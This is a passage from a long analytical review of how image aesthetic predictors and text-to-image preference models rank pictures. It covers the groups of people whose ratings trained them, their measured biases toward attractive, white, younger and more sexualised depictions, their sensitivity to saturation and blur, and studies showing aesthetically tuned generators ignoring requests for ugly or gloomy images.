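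AVA's votes come from DPChallenge, an English-language site, and date from 2002 to 2012. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities. The Simulacra ratings came from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of them. According to the collection's documentation, its raters were mostly western and their taste would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Eighteen people rated the logos.

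Schuhmann decided by eye how to combine the datasets, as he had with the linear head, and included each one once because those results looked best to him. In the video he says he can no longer find some of the code and asks for volunteers to continue the project. LAION later sought new ratings through a volunteer network. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky call the original data limited and describe a version of the predictor that uses a larger CLIP model but the same three datasets. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

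These facts show that a small and unrepresentative group supplied the ratings, but not that a different group would have produced a different predictor. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) ran small online experiments in which people rated pictures of buildings, and found no effect of the raters' region. The predictor's scores partly matched their ratings, with the largest gaps at the extremes. The experiments covered only buildings, and samples this small could easily miss a real difference.

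Higashi offers a more informative comparison, because 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks. A model of the first group's average taste predicted the students' ratings almost as well as a model of the students' own average taste (correlations of 0.466 and 0.473). The students also agreed with one another more about art than the first group did. Raters from East Asia might therefore have produced a predictor with much the same bias against abstract painting. However, the students are no more representative of the world than DPChallenge's members, and the comparison does not cover African or Islamic art.

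### Descriptive scores instead of one verdict

Taylor and colleagues think any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, so they recommend pluralistic evaluation, in which developers measure separate, describable properties of images and state which of them a generator is meant to have. A score for photorealism would then measure how photographic a picture looks without implying that every picture should look that way. AVA already contains the beginnings of this, because Murray and colleagues grouped photographs into 14 styles, such as "motion blur" and "long exposure".

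Newer scorers show that aesthetic criteria can vary by theme. *Open World Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) judges an image against a chosen theme, and in one example a picture with a generic score of 3.5 out of 10 gets 9.0 for the theme "Digital Glitch". Criteria can also vary by person. In Higashi's analysis of art ratings, predictions based on the group's average taste had a correlation of 0.43 with a person's actual ratings. Giving the model 100 of that person's ratings raised the correlation to 0.58.

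Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist, because a firm that wants to call its generator the best gains little from a report that different generators suit different tastes. They also warn against treating inclusion as the goal. People already use image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent, and a filter that selects more images of women may make that easier.

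Even with pluralistic measurement, a developer who filters training data still has to keep some images and discard others. The developer could partly address this by ranking images within each kind, comparing bowls with bowls and abstract paintings with abstract paintings. Such a filter could keep the highest-scoring tenth of the Met's Islamic collection instead of none of it, although the selection would still depend on the predictor's scores.

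## Controlled tests for bias toward faces, groups and surface features

The caption audit by Taylor and colleagues couldn't show whether the LAION predictor responds to women or to the way websites photograph them. An edit can separate such explanations. If a researcher changes one thing in a picture and scores both versions, everything else stays the same, and

effect of the edit = score of the edited picture − score of the original

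Suppose a photograph of a grey lake scores 7.2, and a copy with a slightly warmer tint scores 7.5. The tint must have caused the difference of 0.3, because nothing else changed. A correlation between warmth and score across thousands of photographs couldn't establish this, since the warmer ones may also be better in other ways.

Comparing a scorer's ratings of an image before and after an edit isolates the effect of one feature only if the edit changes nothing else. This is easy with a tint but very hard with attractiveness or race. The comparison also doesn't show whether people share the scorer's preference unless they rate the same two images.

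### How people rank attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) starts with human raters because preference models learn from them. Each of 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four portraits. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All were told the portraits were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. After ranking, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

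The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes can't affect it. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). Faces that looked trustworthy also ranked somewhat higher, but familiar faces did not.

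Offerman found that, for pictures of buildings, other questions did no better than LAION's, which asks raters how much they like the picture. Wording may matter more for faces, where raters can confuse their reaction to the person with their opinion of the picture.

This part of the study still shows only a correlation. Good lighting can make a person look attractive and also improve the photograph, and the team checked the photographs only for blur. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so a high rank may have influenced the rating.

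### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as LMArena show users pictures from two generators, ask which is better, and turn many such votes into an Elo rating for each generator. The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

chance that the higher-rated one wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard. From each set they took a less attractive real face and a more attractive generated one, and treated real and generated faces as two competing generators. Over 10,000 runs with the votes in random order, the generated faces had an average rating of 1,562 and the real ones 1,438. This 124-point gap corresponds to a 67% win rate for the generated faces. The gap was 117 points under the fidelity instruction and 131 under the aesthetic one. When the team reversed the selection to make the real faces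 more attractive, they led by only 12 points, which corresponds to a 52% win rate.

The difference in attractiveness was larger in the first contest, where the generated faces averaged 68 and the real ones 34, than in the second, where the real faces averaged 64 and the generated ones 54. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 points ahead when attractiveness is equal. Participants therefore may not have considered the real photographs better pictures, which weakens the claim that attractiveness overrode quality.

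Choosing the pairs by attractiveness also makes the gap larger than ordinary voting would. Mannering's team presents the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as an estimate of the error in any existing leaderboard. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't involve faces.

### Sixteen thousand edited faces

The team then tested the scorers on edited versions of 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They made the edits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can encode a face, alter one attribute and redraw it. CelebA-HQ labels 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". Editing each portrait at four random strengths per attribute gave 4 × 40 × 100 = 16,000 images. Scorers that need a prompt received "a photo of a face".

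The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the strength of the edits.

| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Second strongest | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | attractive | chubby (−0.58) | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | young (0.56) | 0.64 |
| HPS v3 | attractive | oval face (0.47) | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive | pointy nose (0.49) | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes (−0.39) | wearing necklace (−0.34) | 0.30 |
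| LAION predictor | blond hair (0.37) | pointy nose (0.35) | not in its top five |
| CLIP | heavy makeup (−0.33) | bushy eyebrows (0.33) | not in its top five |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models, though for MPS it was nearly tied with a pointy nose. The LAION predictor showed no such pattern. Its other leading correlates were earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache. Mannering's team sees no connection among them, but most of these features are more common in portraits of women, which would fit the caption audit.

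Several preference models started from CLIP, which did not favour attractive faces, so the preference probably came from training on human choices. ImageReward's lower figure is consistent with the experiment on wording, because its annotators had to put alignment and fidelity first. But ImageReward also uses a different network and different images, so the instructions may not explain the lower figure. When the team replaced the fixed prompt with a caption written for each image, the correlations generally fell, and ImageReward's disappeared.

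One weak point is the editor, which learned what "attractive" means from labels on celebrity photographs, where attractive people may also be younger, more heavily made up or better lit. Making a face more "attractive" can therefore change its apparent age, makeup and lighting too. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their editor may change more than its target. The other 39 attributes are a partial control because they passed through the same editor. They help rule out a fault common to all its edits as the reason attractiveness stands out, but not a fault specific to the "attractive" edits.

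They therefore also tested unedited photographs with HPS v3, the only one of the five scorers trained partly on real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. In a regression that gradually discarded the less useful of CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes, "attractive" was the last to remain. Using unedited photographs avoids the editor's faults, but attractive people may appear in better photographs. Each test avoids the other's main weakness, so together they make a good case for a bias toward attractiveness.

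In an extreme example, Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 2022, drew an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. The team gave a blurred copy of that image to GPT-Image-2, from 2026, and asked for an unattractive face. The new image had no obvious faults, but ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS all scored it lower than the older one.

### What happens to generated faces

To see whether the bias affects generators, Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPS v2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate network that was trained on labeled real photographs and matched the labels 81% of the time. Attractiveness rose in both generators over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The fine-tuned face generator often turned non-white faces white.

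Steering images toward higher scores had a similar effect, even when it contradicted the prompt. The team used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise, to raise the HPS v2.1 score for "a photo of an unattractive face". Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPS v2.1 receives the prompt and should penalize this mismatch, but its average score for the PixArt-α pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

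In a longer test on 300 PixArt-α portraits, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all age changes made the face younger.

### Correcting the score

The team's remedy adjusts a preference model's output without retraining it:

corrected score = score + b × attractiveness + c

They choose b and c by minimizing

(corrected score − score)² + λ × mutual information

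averaged over a set of images. Mutual information measures how much a face's attractiveness reveals about its corrected score, and it is zero if it reveals nothing. The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

Mannering and colleagues generated 50,000 portraits, 10,000 from each of five generators. They used 1,000 images per generator to set b and c and the other 9,000 for testing. Across four preference models, correlations with attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPS v3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation dropped from 0.33 to 0.09.

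This test of the correction is easier to pass than it looks, because the same network supplies the attractiveness values for both the correction and the check. Any bias in that network remains in the corrected scores. The correction also shouldn't apply when a prompt asks for an attractive person. The team considers careful wording of the raters' instructions the more lasting remedy, since it keeps some of the bias out of the data.

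### Race, sex and clothing

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for demographic bias by scoring sets of pictures designed to differ only in the person's race or sex, using prompts with positive and negative words as well as occupations. They then used ReNO to raise each score and checked how the people in the pictures changed.

The second test required starting noise that made a plain prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" produce a person from a given group. The researchers found this noise by adjusting random noise until the picture resembled reference images of, say, a Black female doctor. After optimization, they classified each person by comparing the picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings for people in a photo database who had stated their own race and gender.

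| Scorer | Ranking of matched pictures by race | Non-white people classified as white after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | white highest, Asian lowest | 89% |
| ImageReward | white highest, Asian lowest | 76% |
| CLIP | Black generally lowest | 36% |
| PickScore | smaller differences in the same direction | – |
| VQAScore | white above Black for positive words, below for negative | – |

VQAScore is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. It gave higher scores to pictures of white people when the description was favourable and to pictures of Black people when it was unfavourable, a reversal that resembles a stereotype. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest even for words such as "dishonest", so their ranking doesn't seem to depend on whether the description is flattering.

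The shift toward white faces could also have come from the generator. The starting noise came from a special search, and almost any change to it might return the generator to its usual picture of a doctor. However, when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, people from other groups mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward some even became Black. This suggests that the scorers were a cause, though the generator's own tendencies may have strengthened the effect.

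According to the classifier, optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and optimizing for CLIP turned more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues saw the opposite change with HPS v2.1, but they used plain portraits, while these prompts named occupations. The direction of the change may depend on both the scorer and the prompts.

In the matched pictures, men generally scored higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women for jobs that mostly women hold. The exceptions all favored men, who outscored women for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. The differences were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, probably because these gave the scorer other evidence of the person's job.

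PickScore had the largest effect on clothing. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-body photographs of people doing ordinary things, such as holding a book or riding a bike. After optimization, a classifier flagged sexual content in 19 percentage points more of the pictures of women and 7 points more of those of men. The team also measured

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

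with each part measured in pixels. Exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. ImageReward and the LAION predictor also raised the rate of sexual content more for women with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

The team notes that pictures within a matched set can differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well as in the attribute being tested, and that it is unclear what changing only a person's race would mean.

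### Skin lightness and the editing tool

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tests the effect of skin lightness, which a program can change without altering the rest of the image. Xu lightened and darkened only the skin in 210 real portraits, by up to 15 points on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and compared each version's score with the original's. Xu repeated this on 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL.

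On the generated faces, the LAION predictor scored darker skin higher throughout the range. When Xu used it to select the best of four images, the skin in the selected images was 26 degrees darker on a dermatological scale, about one of the six steps in a common classification of skin types. On the real faces, the predictor scored the originals highest, gave lower scores when the skin was made either lighter or darker, and showed only a slight bias toward lighter skin.

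Xu attributes the result to how Stable Diffusion XL renders different skin tones. But each edited picture was compared with its own original, so differences between the originals can't fully explain the result. Perhaps the generated faces were brightly lit, and darkening them made the pictures better. In either case, an effect measured on generated images may not hold for photographs.

As a control, Xu also made edits unrelated to skin tone. Positive numbers in the table mean the edited photographs scored lower than the originals.

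| Edit | LAION predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lighter or darker | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| Everything except skin lighter or darker | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Hues shifted | 0.032 | 0.095 | −0.040 | −0.004 |
| Whole picture blurred | 0.436 | −0.354 | 0.162 | −0.013 |

Changing the background lowered the LAION predictor's score and PickScore about as much as changing the skin did. Without this control, the drop could have been mistaken for an effect specific to skin. The result doesn't contradict the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because changing lightness by 15 steps doesn't change a person's apparent race.

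Editing tools can produce false results, as a test of body width shows. Xu stretched or squeezed the torso in 54 generated pictures, and three of the four scorers clearly preferred the originals to both the wider and narrower versions. Because stretching also distorts the image, and the scores fell as the distortion grew, this result may not reflect a preference for average bodies. Xu therefore draws no conclusion about body shape, and proposes that an attribute is suitable for such tests only if an edit can change it by a measurable amount while leaving the composition alone and adding almost no damage to the image. Skin lightness meets these conditions, unlike body width.

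### Saturation, blur and brightness

Surface features are the easiest to edit without changing the rest of the image. *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied the saturation of 20 ordinary photographs and rescored them with HPS v2 and ImageReward. With each scorer, the score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs. Chance alone would produce this result for about one photograph at most.

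This helps to explain why HPS v2 and ImageReward gave higher average scores as researchers raised classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20, even though the pictures became oversaturated and developed visible faults. Guidance also makes pictures match their prompts better, so this experiment alone can't show whether colour or prompt match raised the scores. The edited photographs isolate the effect of colour, because extra saturation doesn't make them match the prompt any better. The LAION predictor and PickScore didn't show the same upward trend. PickScore's users had liked fairly high guidance, but not necessarily this high.

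People may also prefer more saturated pictures, in which case the scorers are predicting their choices correctly. Nobody rated the 20 photographs at each level of saturation, so the test can't show where the scores differ from people's preferences.

More surprisingly, Xu's table shows that PickScore gave strongly blurred portraits higher scores than the originals, whereas the LAION predictor penalized blur about six times as much as changes to skin. Half the blurred versions came from shrinking the picture and enlarging it again, and these also scored higher on PickScore. Blur smooths skin, so PickScore's bias toward young, attractive faces may contribute to the higher scores, but checking this would require a test on pictures without people.

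A gain of 0.013 from blurring is not negligible on HPS v2's small scale, although Xu regards the scorer as practically insensitive because its numbers are so small. Scores from the related HPS v2.1 typically varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 among Mannering's portraits from a single generator.

The brightness edits had milder effects. Making everything except the skin either lighter or darker lowered the LAION and PickScore scores but had no clear effect on ImageReward. None of these experiments changed texture separately from sharpness, so they can't show whether a scorer rewards the glossy surfaces that people associate with AI images.

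Developers can use similar edits in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard. During training, a program randomly changes each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation and adds noise, but keeps the recorded vote the same. This makes colour a less reliable clue to the winner, so the model should rely on it less. But some voters may have chosen a picture for its colour, and this training also weakens what the model learns from those votes.

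### Colour and anatomy in VLM judges

VLMs used as judges have related faults. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compares five VLMs' quality ratings of photographs with people's ratings. In one collection, people's ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) but a strong one with sharpness (0.60). The VLMs' ratings correlated too strongly with colourfulness and too weakly with sharpness. A simple model trained on the VLMs' internal states did better on both, so those states held useful information that the ratings didn't reflect. The study didn't edit the photographs to test the effect of either feature, so these results are only correlations.

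Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (*What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, AAAI 2026) built separate image collections to test judges on one attribute at a time. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 pictures of a 3D human body from a fixed camera, half with normal joint angles and half with impossible ones. For composition, they placed pairs of household objects in known directions from each other. For style, they generated pictures in six styles, such as anime and realism. For aesthetics, they used scores from another model, AesExpert, as the correct answers, so that test measures agreement with a scorer rather than with people.

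| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style | Aesthetics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78% | 99% | 79% | 0.67 |
| Best VLM fine-tuned for the task | 58% | 91% | 82% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 75% | 62% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 71% | 60% | 0.26 |

Guessing gives 50% on the first three tests. The general-purpose models date from 2024, so current ones may do better, but even after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, accuracy on anatomy stayed far below the human result. The judges often called energetic but possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball, anatomically wrong. When Parthasarathy and colleagues had the models state the joint angles first, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy on the final question stayed between 46% and 54%.

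The same team collected ratings of generated pictures from more than 40 AI researchers, who judged each pair for overall quality and six separate attributes. PickScore's correlation with the overall ratings was 0.50, GPT-4o's was 0.46, and HPS v2 and ImageReward each reached 0.40. The researchers' overall ratings were closely related to every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Claude's overall ratings depended heavily on whether those objects were present, and GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were only weakly related to one another. A model can therefore agree with people about which picture is better while weighting the attributes differently.

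## Tests with prompts that ask for ugly or unhappy images

A preference model's score combines how good a picture looks with how well it fits the prompt. The two usually go together, because most people who ask for a rowing boat want an attractive picture of one. They conflict when someone asks for a blurred, gloomy boat, as they did when Mannering and colleagues prompted for an unattractive face. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that the user's request should take priority over general taste in such cases. Their experiments, first described in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), test whether the request takes priority in practice.

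### Rewriting 300 captions

The team took 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four visual qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion, and looked up how the labelling guide for VisionReward describes a bad result for each. The VLM Qwen3-VL then rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results. In *aas benchmark 2*, the team's published set of prompts and scores, a caption about a green and blue fire hydrant becomes a request for a hydrant on a "dark, fragmented sidewalk" with jagged edges and oppressive shadows.

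Ten generators each made a clean picture from every original caption and a second picture from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL judged which of the two better matched the rewritten prompt, and the team graded the scorers against its answers. To check these judgments, eighteen people each rated ten images from a sample of 40. Excluding ties, Qwen3-VL agreed with their average answer 92% of the time. The sample left out pictures that might upset people, so it is a weaker check on the gloomiest prompts.

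### How often scorers chose the wrong picture

Each scorer received the rewritten prompt and both pictures. The table shows how often it gave the higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL had rejected.

| Model | Wrong choice |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 3.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-Chat, as a second judge | 14.7% |
| PickScore | 14.9% |
| HPS v1 | 16.5% |
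| ImageReward | 23.8% |
| MPS | 29.4% |
| HPS v2.1 | 43.5% |
| HPS v3 | 61.9% |

The published figures imply that the requested picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. Most of HPS v3's errors must therefore be cases where it preferred a clean picture that ignored the prompt. The imbalance also raises the score of any model that favors the requested pictures for some other reason. A measure that corrects for the imbalance, on which 0.5 is chance, gives 0.89 for BLIP, 0.81 for CLIP, 0.71 for PickScore and 0.39 for HPS v3.

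Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training, not the difficulty of the prompts, causes the errors. PickScore, MPS and the first two versions of HPS started from CLIP, and ImageReward started from BLIP. All five did worse than the networks they started from. The comparison doesn't cover HPS v3, because the team didn't test the VLM it started from. Su and colleagues found a similar loss on questions about counts and positions. But the scorers differ too much for a general verdict. PickScore and HPS v1 disagreed with Qwen3-VL about as often as GPT-5-Chat did, so the claim that the scorers perform very poorly really applies to the two newer versions of HPS. The annotators for HPS v3 were told not to consider only how well a picture fits the text, which may partly explain its results.

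HPS v3 does respond to the request, as its scores for the two hydrants show.

| Picture | Scored with the original caption | Scored with the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hydrant | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Dark, broken hydrant | −5.1 | 7.7 |

Changing the prompt raised the dark hydrant's score by 12.8 points, but the clean picture stayed ahead. It had started 17.4 points higher and gained another 1.3 with the new prompt, even though it didn't follow it. In the first 16 examples in *aas benchmark 2*, the requested picture always scored higher with the rewritten prompt than with the original caption, but it overtook the clean picture only twice.

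### Aligned generators and their base versions

Guo and colleagues call a generator aligned if its developers have tuned it to human preferences. In the next table, a generator followed a request if Qwen3-VL judged that its second picture matched the rewritten prompt better than its clean picture did. This test is lenient, because a slight blur can be enough to pass. The HPS v3 scores all use the original caption, so they measure how conventionally attractive the pictures are. A low score in the last column fits the user's request.

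| Generator | Requests followed | HPS v3, clean picture | HPS v3, requested picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP) | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux (trained with Pref-GRPO) | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
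| the same, trained on GenEval | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| the same, trained on PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev after training with DanceGRPO. For nearly two thirds of the prompts, its attempt at an ugly picture matched the request no better than its ordinary picture did.

The team compared three aesthetically aligned generators with their base versions, prompt by prompt. An effect size r of 0 means neither version tends to score higher, and researchers usually call 0.5 large. On HPS v3, the aligned versions' requested pictures tended to score higher, with an r of 0.81 for DanceFlux, 0.70 for the PickScore-trained model and 0.59 for Playground 2.5, which the team treats as an aligned form of Stable Diffusion XL. A second scorer, which the team trained on VisionReward's labels and which doesn't see the prompt, gave 0.72, 0.45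 and 0.35, in the same order. All these differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

A generator's score can rise even when it still follows the request. The PickScore-trained model followed requests about as often as its base version (p = 0.57), although training raised the HPS v3 score of its requested pictures by 4.1 points and of its clean ones by only 1.7. Its blurred boat is apparently still blurred, but prettier than the user wanted. DanceFlux and Playground 2.5, however, followed significantly fewer requests than their base versions.

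The effect depends on the reward. Training on GenEval or with Pref-GRPO, which both focus on following prompts, made the generators follow slightly more of the requests. FLUX.1 Krea did best in its family, but its developers started from a rawer model than FLUX.1-dev, so the two aren't directly comparable.

DanceFlux also cleaned up existing ugly pictures. The team gave it and FLUX.1 Krea some of the pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made ugly, along with the rewritten prompts, and had both models rework them. The HPS v3 score rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Krea. Since both models tidied the pictures, only the difference of about one point can be due to DanceFlux's heavier alignment.

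### Angry faces and anti-war pictures

To test emotions separately, the team had Nano Banana generate happy pictures and then edit each one to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave the rest unchanged. Each scorer then rated both pictures against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each scorer rated the edited picture higher.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
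|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPS v3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt specified anger, HPS v3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a happy face scored 14.6, the sad version 12.8, the angry version 11.4 and the fearful version 10.6.

In this test, the happy picture was always the original and the negative one was always an edited copy, so a scorer that penalizes traces of editing would get the same results. BLIP's success doesn't rule this out, because BLIP wasn't trained to judge quality. Editing originally angry faces to look happy would show whether traces of editing explain the results. Anger may also make a face less attractive, and several preference models penalize less attractive faces.

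Tests of the generators themselves provide separate evidence, without any editing. Guo and colleagues gave them prompts that mentioned an emotion only once, in an otherwise neutral description, and used BLIP to measure how clearly the face showed it. DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1-dev for anger (0.27 against 0.51), fear (0.33 against 0.50) and sadness (0.36 against 0.48). It scored higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50), so training had evidently not weakened its response to emotions in general.

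The team also tried prompts for social criticism. For one about the horror of war, DanceFlux made a tidy picture with a warm, even happy mood, while Nano Banana and Krea kept the horror. HPS v3 scored DanceFlux's picture 15.0 and Nano Banana's 11.9. It also scored DanceFlux above Krea in all 20 pairs of a further comparison, but this is limited evidence because DanceFlux was trained on an earlier version of HPS and outscores Krea on ordinary captions too.

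Guo and colleagues call this softening a form of ideological "censorship", though they think it was probably unintended. They refuse to measure how critical a picture is because they consider any such number unreliable, and instead publish the pictures for readers to judge. They acknowledge that Playground 2.5 is an exception, since it is aesthetically aligned and still conveyed the criticism. The evidence therefore supports a complaint about DanceFlux better than one about aligned generators in general.

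### The score for *The Scream*

HPS v3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23. It gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even though the prompt asked for Fauvism, a movement known for unnatural colour that the team traces to this painting. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the two paintings scored about 2.3 and 3.5 standard deviations below that average. Three works from LAPIS, a collection of rated art, scored between −4.28 and −1.25.

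Qwen3-VL wrote a purely factual caption for each work so that scoring wouldn't depend on interpreting the painting's meaning. The team also scored about 10,000 works from LAPIS, and some scorers ranked them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion v1.4. The LAION predictor, which scores images without a prompt, similarly gives abstract paintings low marks.

These comparisons are weaker than the ones between hydrants, because a preference model's scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. A better test would score *The Scream* and a conventionally pretty picture of a figure on a bridge with the same caption.

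### Whose preference should count

In their position paper, Guo and colleagues accept that average human taste exists as a statistic, but they object to using it to overrule a particular person. They compare an aligned generator to a sorting machine that throws away sour pineapples even when a customer has ordered one. If users can't get an ugly picture by asking for it, the developer has settled a question of taste in advance and left them no way to dissent. Guo and colleagues suspect that developers do this partly to protect their reputations. They give no direct evidence of this, but their argument about autonomy doesn't depend on motive, because a well-meaning developer can overrule a user just as effectively.

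Guo and colleagues add that ugliness has uses. The Dadaists used it to confront the First World War, and the philosopher Theodor Adorno thought art must use ugliness to denounce the world that produces it. A steady supply of cheerful pictures could also set unrealistic standards for how people ought to feel. Guo and colleagues warn that, over time, users may adjust their requests to what the generator does well, and people who see polished pictures everywhere may come to prefer them. Developers would then train the next scorer on those preferences. The experiments don't test either of these long-term effects.

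*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, an ICML workshop paper, compares preference training to the Salon, the official Paris exhibition whose rejected works were shown separately in 1863. It notes that prevailing taste at first rejected Impressionism and Cubism. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since juries must also have rejected many works that are now forgotten. The paper also argues that styles arise as responses to particular materials and circumstances, and that a model trained without these reproduces only surface features. If so, a generator that followed prompts perfectly could produce the look of Expressionism, but its user would still have to provide the reason for the style.

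### Objections to the argument

Most people probably want attractive pictures when they haven't said otherwise. This weakens the paper's broader complaints about defaults that show a polished, sanitized world, but it doesn't justify ignoring an explicit request. A developer can apparently offer both attractive defaults and ugly images on request. Nano Banana's clean pictures score about as well on HPS v3 as those of FLUX.1-dev, and it still followed 99% of the requests for ugly ones. Google hasn't published how it achieved this, so the result doesn't show how to train a model to do both.

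Guo and colleagues propose letting users set how strongly general taste affects their pictures. Negative guidance, which steers a generator away from qualities the user lists, such as "sharp" or "beautiful", already offers a partial substitute. It sometimes produced better results than Nano Banana but needs careful tuning for each picture.

Another objection is that requests for ugly pictures are rare. The team doesn't measure how common they are, so the size of the harm is unknown. Rarity does help explain why the fault persists. If one prompt in a hundred asks for something ugly, a scorer that gets every such case wrong loses only one percentage point on an ordinary accuracy test. Fixing it may have few drawbacks, since Su and colleagues improved a scorer's interpretation of prompts without lowering its accuracy on human preferences.

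The prompts are also vague, and no artist wrote them. One asks for a bathroom that appears "random and unfinished, lacking clear intent or design", which is language from a labelling guide and doesn't specify what image would satisfy it. Guo and colleagues answer that BLIP and CLIP usually identify the right picture, so the prompts must be clear enough. That is a fair reply when the task is to tell a dark hydrant from a clean one, but it doesn't show that the prompts resemble what people with an artistic purpose would write.

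Some of the errors counted against the scorers may be mistakes by the judge, Qwen3-VL. In one case Nano Banana returned a plain blue rectangle when asked for a distorted scene of a boy swinging a bat, and Qwen3-VL still chose it over a clean picture of the boy. HPS v3 reasonably preferred the clean picture, but this counted as an error. Qwen3-VL had also written the prompts it was judging. Such mistakes probably don't explain HPS v3's result, given the human check and GPT-5-Chat's 85% agreement, but they could account for much of PickScore's 15% error rate.

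Guo and colleagues trained their second scorer on VisionReward's labels, which reflect the mainstream taste they criticize. Those labels suit the scorer's purpose because it is used only to measure how far pictures depart from convention, not to decide which pictures are good. Qwen3-VL's assessments of which picture fits the prompt don't depend on this scorer.

The objection that HPS v3 wasn't built to rate paintings applies only to the scores for real art. Guo and colleagues reply that modern generators can imitate the styles of these works, that failing to recognize important works is itself a bias, and that training on the scores will discourage such styles whatever the reason for the low scores. The last reply is only partly right. GRPO compares pictures made for the same prompt, so low scores for all Expressionist pictures wouldn't discourage the style if the most Expressionist one still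 scored highest. But a developer who filtered training data with a fixed cut-off would still lose the paintings. The results for the team's 2,928 photographs that use blur, darkness or distortion on purpose are harder to dismiss, because HPS v3's training data included real photographs and it still ranked these below the output of many AI generators.

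## Professional artists and general users as raters of generated images

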